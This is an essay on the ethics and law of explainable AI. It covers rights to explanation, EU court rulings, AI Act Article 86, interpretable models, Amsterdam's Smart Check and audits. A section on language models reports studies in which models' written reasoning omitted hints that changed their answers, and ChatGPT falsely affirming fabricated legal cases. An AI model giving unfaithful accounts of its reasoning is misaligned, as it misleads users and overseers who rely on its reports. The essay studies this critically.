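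Kasirzadeh thinks some relevant facts may never fit into the structure. In 2019 a judge in Rhode Island dismissed a speeding charge against a 96-year-old man who had been driving his son, who had cancer, to the doctor. The judge called him "a good man", and Kasirzadeh doubts that anyone could represent such a judgement in a neural network. An input for medical journeys would be easy to add once somebody had thought of it, but the judge could respond to a fact that nobody had listed beforehand. Human discretion needs justification as well, because another driver might fairly ask why a judge's opinion of someone's character should decide a speeding case.

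Kasirzadeh's fullest explanation also includes things nobody would dispute, such as the mathematical proof that the equations used in training follow from the chain rule of calculus. But Nora might well dispute the company's idea of a good employee, and the main value of the upper levels is that they reveal choices like this. They don't show that the choices were good. Kasirzadeh treats that as a separate matter, which people judge by their own values.

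### Why institutions might owe people an explanation

Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to explanations, even if a perfect one would leave the rent claimant's question open. The paper derives this right from an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put one's interests to those who decide and to pursue them within an institution's rules. People need to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and hold officials to account for mistakes and unfairness, especially in institutions they can't avoid, such as courts and welfare offices.

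Such an interest supports a right only if it is important and widely shared, if the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and if nobody could reasonably reject the burden the right imposes. Vredenburgh thinks explanations meet all these conditions, whether an algorithm or an ordinary bureaucracy makes the decisions.

Vredenburgh has in mind two kinds of explanation, both very different from a SHAP chart. To influence a rule or hold an official to account, people need a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what generally causes the outcome that the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan. Vredenburgh distinguishes this from a counterfactual about the model. In the rent supplement case, the counterfactual implies that the claimant should have fallen behind with her rent, whereas a normative explanation would state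 that the city ranks households by their risk of eviction and why it prefers this to ranking them by hardship.

On Vredenburgh's account, the right to explanation is largely a right to the beginnings of a justification. The city only has to state its rule and its main reasons, which the claimant can then challenge. The reasons don't have to be ones that every reasonable citizen would accept.

XAI can still help here. Engineers can build a simpler model whose readable rules approximate those of a complex one, and officials can add the reasons for the rules. Vredenburgh calls such explanations possible and cheap, which seems optimistic given Babic and Cohen's imaginary law school, where the simplified rule would have misled an applicant. But Vredenburgh is stricter when the stakes are high and a system imposes harms or distributes things to which people are entitled. In those cases, the right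 to explanation forbids procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to meet the rules.

People would also get free expert help. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices that denied them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Earlier, they could have called a caseworker to find out which signature was missing, but after the change they had nobody to call.

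*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) starts from duties instead of rights. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Brand and Nannini hold that a moral duty binds both sides. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her application on its merits must accept that the bank's employee could demand the same if they changed places. Both must also be able to share the reasons behind the duty. A machine can't change places with an applicant, so the duty stays with the employee. But an employee who approves whatever an opaque system recommends has no reason to share except that "the AI said so", and in their view has become an extension of the machine.

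An explanation can restore the relationship. The employee sees what the system relied on, judges whether those are good reasons, and either adopts them or rejects the recommendation. Brand and Nannini conclude that XAI has moral value as an instrument but no "normative character" of its own.

Brand and Nannini make a rare attempt to connect a SHAP chart to a justification step by step, but the employee does all the justifying. The employee must therefore have the authority to disagree with the chart and must actually read it, which many of Spillner and colleagues' participants hardly did. Brand and Nannini may also exaggerate how arbitrary it is to rely on an opaque system, since a good record is a reason to trust the system's predictions, even if it is not a reason to use them against an applicant.

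Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes serve important moral purposes, but argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, nobody has a right to one. According to MINT Research's 2025 summary of their argument, a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh can use existing law to answer that such a right is feasible, since American lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal and British employers must give reasons for a dismissal on request. It is harder to show that explanations are necessary, because an auditor might find and correct an unfair rule without anyone explaining anything to the people it affects.

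### Contesting reasons that nobody can see

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complicated, proprietary model for identifying weak teachers, and fired some teachers partly because of its results. Nobody could tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain.

The question contains a good reply to the fifth premise. People can't dispute a reason they can't see, so an explanation may be a means to justification even if it isn't a justification itself. The rent claimant, for example, didn't know that paying on time had counted against her until the city explained her score. A post-hoc method could have given her the fact she needed to object.

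Vredenburgh describes an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, then checked whether each fortnight's income had been too high for the benefit received. Someone who earned everything in the summer and claimed benefits in the winter could therefore get a demand for money they didn't owe. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken demands without a detailed account of their own case.

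That explanation was a single sentence about a general rule. Post-hoc methods mostly explain single cases, so a chart for one person might have shown only that "winter income" was too high. The Australian case is better evidence that people need explanations than that they need XAI.

Vredenburgh also considers whether evidence of wrongdoing alone would be enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs for which he was qualified. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father, and Vredenburgh argues that they wouldn't know whether they had anything to complain about without the employer's reasons for using the test.

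This shows that people need reasons, but Behm would have learned little more from a bar labelled "personality score" than he did from his friend. People can sometimes demand a justification without first having an explanation. Under American discrimination law, an employer whose hiring shows a suspicious statistical pattern must justify its practice, even if nobody knows why any particular applicant was rejected.

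The reply therefore shows that explanations are relevant to justification, but not that an explanation is enough to justify a decision. Vredenburgh agrees that people can't use an explanation to overturn a refusal of benefits if there is no appeals process, but adds that an appeals process is useless to people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

### What European law requires

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way. An organisation can make them only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person consents. It must also provide safeguards, which normally include the person's right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. People can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed whether this amounts to a right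 to explanation, as *Explanation and the right to explanation* notes.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency hadn't given her enough information to understand her score. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

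Although the Austrian ruling became final, the city of Vienna refused to enforce it, and the agency provided nothing more. The information it had already given CK also seemed false, since it suggested that her credit standing was very good. A Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year to check them against. The court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

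In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also can't refuse to explain a system because it is complicated. The Court added that the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

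The Court objected to formulas because people can't understand them, not because they leave the moral question unanswered, so its ruling supports the critics less than it may appear to. If the GDPR applied to the rent supplement, the counterfactual about arrears might well satisfy it, but the claimant still wouldn't know why thrift should count against her. The "principles" in the judgment are those the company applied, whether or not they were good ones.

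The Court agrees with the defenders of XAI, however, about the purpose of explanations. It held that the main purpose of an explanation is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, and that they can't fully do either without understanding the reasons. The GDPR gives people the right to contest a decision, but the provision doesn't specify what the company has to prove in reply.

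Kasirzadeh worries that explanations simple enough for lay people will let companies hide the real reason for a decision. The "equal weighting" explanation was that simple. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly deals with this by distinguishing between audiences. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access that would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. A trained official could also test a formula that would be useless to CK.

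In an earlier case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. This makes it harder for the score's supplier and the bank to answer a complaint by blaming each other.

### Article 86 and the Digital Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when an official makes a real choice after seeing a score, a situation the GDPR right mostly doesn't cover. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one that assesses claims to public benefits or scores credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations"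 of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

A post-hoc method alone can't satisfy Article 86, because a SHAP chart doesn't show whether the official followed the score or ignored it. The main elements of a decision might include the official's reasons, but Article 86 doesn't require anyone to show that those reasons are good.

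It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the wording of Article 86 did not change. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the main rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III don't apply until 2 December 2027. Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions, so it is formally already in force.

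Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no system will be high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 but didn't.

The stated reasons for the delay support the applicant's reading. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and late arrangements for supervision in the member states, and a bank can tell an applicant how it used a score without either. But the postponed rules include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, so even if the applicant's reading is correct, many people won't know they have something to ask about.

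### Whether a right to explanation is the right remedy

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would do much against harmful algorithms. They thought the GDPR was too restrictive and unclear about when such a right applied, and that the explanations computer scientists could produce might not be the "meaningful information" the law required. They also warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that people can protect themselves once they have information, when most lack the time and expertise to use it. They put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as certification and the duty to assess a system's risks in advance, which can improve a system for everyone.

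The Court of Justice has since removed some of the legal uncertainty, but CK's case supports the warning about the burden on individuals. Her dispute was over a contract worth €10 a month, and more than five years after she won in Austria, the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her. Few people would persist for that long, though her case produced a ruling that others can use.

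The limits of post-hoc methods matter most in discrimination law, because a court may require an organisation to justify its decisions. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, in which an organisation treats someone worse on a prohibited ground such as ethnic origin, from indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* (Vale, El-Sharif and Ali, 2022) examines whether post-hoc methods can show that a model complies with this law, and concludes that nobody should rely on them as the only guarantee of fairness.

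In El-Sharif's 2022 summary of the argument, some of the reasons are technical weaknesses, such as imperfect faithfulness and unstable results. The more basic problem is that post-hoc methods aren't designed to compare outcomes between groups.

Suppose that 600 households claim the rent supplement, and 200 of them belong to an ethnic minority. Of those 200, 80 receive it (40%), compared with 320 of the other 400 (80%). The model has no input for ethnic origin, and the chart for every refused household might accurately show that a lack of arrears lowered its score. Perhaps the minority households are less often in arrears because relatives lend each other the rent. Anyone can find the difference in success rates by counting the results by group, which takes simple arithmetic and no XAI.

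Vale and colleagues think post-hoc methods are useful in many cases. Here, one could identify arrears as the probable source of the difference, so the city's lawyers would know what they have to defend. They would then have to persuade a court that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The figures on prevented evictions would be relevant, and so would whether ranking households by hardship could prevent nearly as many.

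## Whether other approaches escape the charge

The city that refused the rent supplement has alternatives to post-hoc methods. It could rank households with a model that claimants can read for themselves. It could also publish its reasons for using the model, give claimants a vote on the rules, or stop scoring people. If a readable model is enough to answer the charge, the fault lies in post-hoc approximation, but if claimants still have the same moral complaint, the problem is more fundamental than the use of post-hoc methods.

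### Models that need no explanation

High-stakes decisions are the wrong place for black boxes, argues Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, and adding an explanation doesn't help. Rudin wants institutions to use interpretable models instead. The main example is COMPAS, which takes more than 130 facts about a defendant. From data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced a complete alternative:

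1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the two tools make errors of each kind at similar rates. The list looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS found it by searching for the rule list $f$ that minimises

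$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ is wrong about person }i]+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

The first part is the share of $n$ past cases that the list gets wrong. The size of $f$ is its number of rules, and $\lambda$ is how much extra error the designer will accept to have one fewer rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a rule stays only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to check them all, so CORELS uses theorems to exclude most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

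Short models are also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

An interpretable model avoids the value choices that post-hoc methods add. If the bank printed the formula of its postcode model in the refusal letter, the applicant could see how much the postcode adds to the score without anyone picking a baseline. The bank could also no longer choose whichever of many explanations suited it, which weakens the premise that explanations mainly serve institutions.

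The model still contains value choices. The CORELS formula gives all errors equal weight, so wrongly predicting an arrest counts the same as wrongly predicting none, although only the first mistake could put a harmless person in jail. The model also predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man who has never committed an offence, though Rudin describes sex as an optional input. The man can understand the rule perfectly and still object to a court holding his age and sex against him. Interpretability makes his objection easier to state, but someone at the court still has to answer it.

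The usual objection to Rudin is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls the general trade-off a myth and points out that DARPA illustrated it, in the announcement of its XAI programme, with a graph based on no data. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin makes the claim more precise by tying it to how noisy the problem is. Loan defaults are noisy, because two people with identical files can behave differently. Such problems usually have many different models with almost the same accuracy, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect, so some of those models are likely to be simple. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not noisy in this sense, and very complex neural networks dominate such tasks, as they do language. Rudin also concedes, in the co-written survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that extremely small models almost always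 lose some accuracy.

So the remedy is much better suited to decisions about credit, bail and benefits than to brain scans or chatbots, and those decisions prompt most of the moral complaints in this debate.

The Rashomon effect can also undermine a justification. Software can now list all the accurate short decision trees for a given dataset. If the bank's list included a tree that ignored postcodes, the bank could no longer claim that it needed them for accuracy. A calculation would have removed the bank's excuse, which counts against the idea that formal analysis itself is the problem. People would still have to choose among the remaining trees, and accuracy wouldn't help them much.

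Interpretable models cost more to build because they require difficult computations and subject expertise, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training. They also threaten the business of selling predictions, since few courts would pay for a model that fits in four lines of text. According to its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could ban black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

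Amsterdam has tried an interpretable model on real welfare applicants. Its Smart Check system used an Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a separate effect for each input, to pick out applications for investigation. The system could not reject anyone, but according to Lighthouse Reports, investigators could demand an applicant's bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their home. According to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), the city found bias in early tests and revised the model, but some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and the city scrapped the system.

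The model's readability didn't prevent this. A list of effects shows how a model treats each input, but someone has to count the results to learn whether it wrongly flags more women than men.

### Looking inside the network

For systems that have no readable equivalent, some researchers study the network itself. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out which parts of a network carry out which steps of its computation. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable idea, then interfere with them. One method is activation patching, in which they copy a piece of internal activity from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. If it does, that piece helped to cause the output. This is stronger evidence than LIME provides, because LIME only imitates the model's outputs.

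Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used related methods in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to trace how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. The team reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take a person several hours to analyse.

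As of 2026, the approach is still a partial success. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) credit it with helping developers correct mistakes, detect harmful requests and steer a model's behaviour. They also write that it explains model behaviour only in part, and describe interpretable language models as a prospect for "someday". They warn that close attention to a model's internals can distract from where its data came from and how its use affects people.

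If the research succeeded completely, it would remove the complaint about faithfulness and largely answer Fazi, who doubts that a network's patterns can be translated into human terms. It could also reveal some wrongs that feature attribution misses. A credit model might combine shopping habits and addresses into an internal pattern that closely tracks ethnic origin, though ethnic origin is not among the inputs. A bar chart of the inputs would spread this pattern over dozens of harmless-looking bars. Finding the pattern inside the network would give a court good evidence.

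However, most of what the critics say is missing is outside the network. For example, the weights wouldn't show why the makers of the American health software chose to predict cost.

### When a model writes its own explanation

A chatbot will give a fluent reply when asked why it gave an answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, denies that these replies are explanations and calls them "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and it produces an explanation in the same way. On Sarkar's account, it can't consult its weights, its training data or a record of its earlier calculations, so the explanation is another output with no special authority about how the first was produced.

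New York lawyers learned this in 2023, after filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real. It replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases.

Sarkar goes too far in calling it theoretically impossible for such a text to reflect the process. If a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning helps produce the answer. A model that explains an answer afterwards can also draw on internal results it computed while processing the earlier text, and experiments can test whether it does so accurately.

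The results so far mostly support Sarkar. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the addition example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the researchers had traced a different method. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. A bank would need new measurements for the model it uses.

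These texts are morally riskier than a SHAP chart because a reader could mistake them for arguments, which nobody would do with a row of bars. A language model could write the refused applicant a courteous letter on why it is fair to consider postcodes, even if nobody at the bank had ever thought about it. The letter would look like a justification, but nobody would hold the reasons it gave or have to give them up if the applicant refuted them.

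Sarkar sees a modest use for the same ability. A system could show a disclaimer that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer, clearly labelled as such. This would take little effort, and the rent claimant might find the arguments helpful when drafting an objection. Sarkar cites experiments in which people reasoned better when a system phrased its explanations as questions, but the disclaimer itself is only a proposal. Sarkar also points out that users often need help with the output more than an account of how the system produced it. Someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a chatbot wants to know what the formula does, and they can check that without knowing anything about the chatbot.

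### Explaining what people decided

All the approaches so far look for the explanation in the machine. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, thinks this is a category error. A network may be hard to follow, but the people who deployed it decided that it was good enough for some purpose, and they can be made to say why. Kroll wants policy to bring out the assumptions behind a system, the choices its makers faced, and their reasons for thinking it adequate, rather than demand an explanation for every output.

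Kroll looks to fields such as aviation for an example to follow. Engineers there begin with properties that must always hold, for example that a pilot's control moves the right part of the wing. They derive requirements from these properties (several motors, in case one fails), write down the design, and have other experts review and test it. A review of this kind could also stop a bad credit model. Kroll thinks a reviewer should reject a model that relies on borrowers' clothes, because dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy, even though well-dressed borrowers may well repay more often. Kroll would call it malpractice for an organisation to deploy a system it can't adequately justify.

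McDermid and colleagues reach a similar position by asking what explains an attribution. If a chart shows that an input has a large weight, that is because the input helped the model score well in training. The developers have to explain why the training data and the scoring measure were the right ones. The makers of a self-driving car, for instance, may accept many false alarms about pedestrians in order to miss fewer real pedestrians. XAI can show the consequences of this trade-off, but a person made it and is accountable for it. McDermid and colleagues conclude that XAI methods don't supply justifying reasons, which have to be sought in human decisions.

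This approach comes closer to what the critics ask for than any other that stays within engineering. It covers much of what lies outside the function, such as the choice of what the model should predict, and it makes particular people responsible. It would have required the developers of the health software to explain in writing why they were predicting cost for a programme meant for the sickest patients, and any doctor who read the explanation could have objected.

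Amsterdam did something similar. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city disclosed that its Smart Check model learned from past applications and used 15 pieces of data, and that the city had analysed it for bias. The city also committed to deciding after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for the people of Amsterdam, and it later concluded that it was not. An explanation of one applicant's score couldn't have led to this conclusion, because it contains no standard that the whole system could fail.

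Documentation takes time, and Kroll notes that popular methods of software development reward teams for quickly delivering something that works, which discourages them from consulting people outside the project. The deeper weakness is that the organisation judges adequacy by its own purposes. In one of Kroll's examples, companies can rarely tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but they keep their advertising systems running because the systems are profitable and get clicks. By the same standard, a bank could honestly record that using postcodes increases its profits. The applicant would then know the bank's real reason, which is more than a SHAP chart provides, but could not overrule it.

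### Certificates and audits

Afroogh and colleagues want to verify black boxes instead of explaining them to the people who use them. Experts in each field would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that pass. Like others who think validation is enough, they compare AI with medicines, and they add that people could rely on certified AI as patients rely on a doctor they trust. Their roadmap includes standard tests for each field, expert review panels, records of a system's accuracy in different settings, and networks of specialists who try to prove the system's outputs wrong.

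They also argue on logical grounds that post-hoc explanation defeats itself. Rudin points out that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, and they add that an imperfect one needs a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on without end. The addition doesn't work, because a partial explanation can be useful even if its gaps are never explained. The experimental evidence they cite is more convincing. In one study of 457 clinicians, a biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even though it came with explanations, which did not alert the clinicians to the bias.

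The case for tamper-resistant logs is strongest for systems in which several AI agents call on one another and on outside tools, in an order not fixed in advance. Such a log makes it possible to reconstruct what the system did, which an attribution for a single model can't do.

The proposal has not itself been tested, and the group acknowledges its drawbacks. Experts bring the biases of their disciplines, certification can create bottlenecks, powerful interests may gain control of the panels, and people without access to a certified expert may lose out. To counter these problems, the group suggests diverse panels and ways for the public to take part.

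Verification answers the charge less well than the explanations it would replace. It does avoid presenting an approximation as a reason. But the health software predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients, so any panel that tested what it was built to do could have certified it. The rent claimant could learn that experts had confirmed the city's predictions of eviction, but not that her record of paying on time had counted against her.

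An independent audit differs from this kind of certificate because outsiders choose the question. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the software's scores with patients' health instead of their costs, and found a problem that checking its predictions would have missed. Through a public-records request, journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of Amsterdam's Smart Check and data on how it had assessed real applicants. Their article reports that the city's pilot had shown the system to be neither fair nor effective.

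Audits depend heavily on access. ProPublica's journalists couldn't see COMPAS's formula when they investigated it in 2016, so they fitted a simple model to its scores. That model included race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal record, but in a more complicated way than their model could capture. Her objection doesn't affect their finding that Black defendants were wrongly labelled high-risk far more often than white defendants, because for that they only had to compare scores with later arrests. Auditors can establish that a system harms people even if they don't know how it works, but they usually can't make anyone stop using it.

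### Councils, literacy and refusal

The political proposals start from this lack of power. McQuillan (2019), in *Towards an anti-fascist AI*, calls for people's councils that would put marginalised groups at the centre of AI practice. Before anyone optimised anything, a council would ask who had defined the problem and why. Given a plan to predict which parents will abuse their children, it could reject the question and ask what poor families need. McQuillan wants technology workers to take part, and cites the Lucas Plan of the 1970s, a proposal by employees of a British arms manufacturer to make socially useful products instead, which the company rejected.

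This alternative responds more directly than any other to the premise that people are owed a say, but it is a principle without a procedure. The talk leaves open who would sit on a council, who would choose the members and whether a company would have to obey it.

Amsterdam's Participation Council was a much milder version. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it consisted of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups who advised the city. The welfare department sought its advice on Smart Check. The city also consulted experts, tested for bias, added technical safeguards and asked for feedback from the people the system would affect, according to 1619 Education, which hosts another copy of the investigation. The council could only advise, so the decision to run the pilot stayed with officials. The council ceased to exist in 2024. Amsterdam's experience is little evidence about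 councils with a veto, which McQuillan's argument requires.

Stamboliev proposes a "post-critical AI literacy". The term comes from the literary scholar Rita Felski, who wanted critics to rebuild things as well as expose them. Stamboliev is wary of courses that teach people to operate or program AI, because media education has often narrowed to such technical training. Stamboliev wants citizens to learn to judge what a system is for and to question the authority of whoever explains it. They should also take part in the decision before a public body deploys any system, perhaps through something like Berlin's citizens' council on climate policy, whose members are residents chosen by lot. Stamboliev admits not knowing who would run such a scheme, and accepts that citizens might vote against systems their governments want.

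To show that public opposition can work, Stamboliev cites the case of an algorithm that Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned to use to recommend training and jobs. A test phase showed that it disadvantaged women and people over 50. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups such as epicenter.works protested, and Stamboliev says their opposition kept the system from going into use. The protests may not have been the only cause, since Austria's data-protection authority also prohibited the system in August 2020.

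Feminist work on XAI is at an earlier stage. In *Careful Explanations*, State and Fahimi ask whether existing methods reinforce or challenge power relations, how to get beyond a two-gender view of the data, and what a "caring" explanation would be like. Their paper is a short outline of work in progress and has no results yet. Their questions overlap with Jin and colleagues' advice to ask whom an explanation is for. The most concrete suggestion from feminist work is still Hancox-Li and Kumar's proposal to show several accounts of a decision side by side, which a bank could try at little expense.

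A more familiar remedy is an appeal to a human being, which gives one person a say in one decision but requires officials with the time and authority to change the outcome. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions, in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and left benefit recipients' basic opposition in place. That isn't evidence that appeals are useless, because they exist to correct wrong decisions, and people may sensibly distrust a system they can appeal against. The study also supports the case for councils, because it found that people who don't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when they were paid to guess accurately. Officials and designers who try to imagine what claimants want may make the same mistake.

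Refusing to deploy a system is the only option that escapes the charge entirely, because it leaves no calculation to explain. Amsterdam and Austria show this is possible. Refusal also has a drawback, since somebody still has to decide which applications to investigate. Amsterdam had hoped Smart Check would be less biased than its existing procedure, and scrapping the model did nothing to improve that procedure.

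### What a council would need to know

Defenders of XAI can reply that if critics replace explanations with votes and hearings, the voters and officials will still need explanations. A council can't judge a system it doesn't understand, and an official who hears an appeal has to know what went wrong. Stamboliev agrees, and writes that citizens can't gain power over AI without transparency and that XAI is still needed to open the black box.

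The Austrian case partly supports this. In 2018 the employment service published a version of its formula, in which being a woman lowered a person's score, being over 50 lowered it much more, and caring for relatives or children lowered it for women only. Opponents could quote these weights, so they did depend on an account of how the system worked. But that account was a table of weights from an interpretable model and involved no post-hoc method.

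A council deciding on Smart Check would mostly need similar information: the 15 pieces of data, the target, what happens to people after a flag, and how often the system wrongly flags women, men, migrants and others. Kroll's disclosures and an independent audit could supply nearly all of this. An attribution for a single applicant would add very little. The counter-charge therefore works against critics who would do without any technical account, but it is a weak defence of SHAP and LIME.

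Individual appeals are different because the rent claimant and the official reviewing her case both need to know what counted in it. The official can look this up if the model is readable. For a black box, the best available explanation may be a counterfactual that the city has checked by rerunning the model, which would at least reveal the missing arrears. A language model's account of its own decision would not be safe to use here. If a city can't give the official anything reliable enough to justify overturning a decision, it can't properly hear the appeal it has promised, which is a good reason to choose a simpler model or none.
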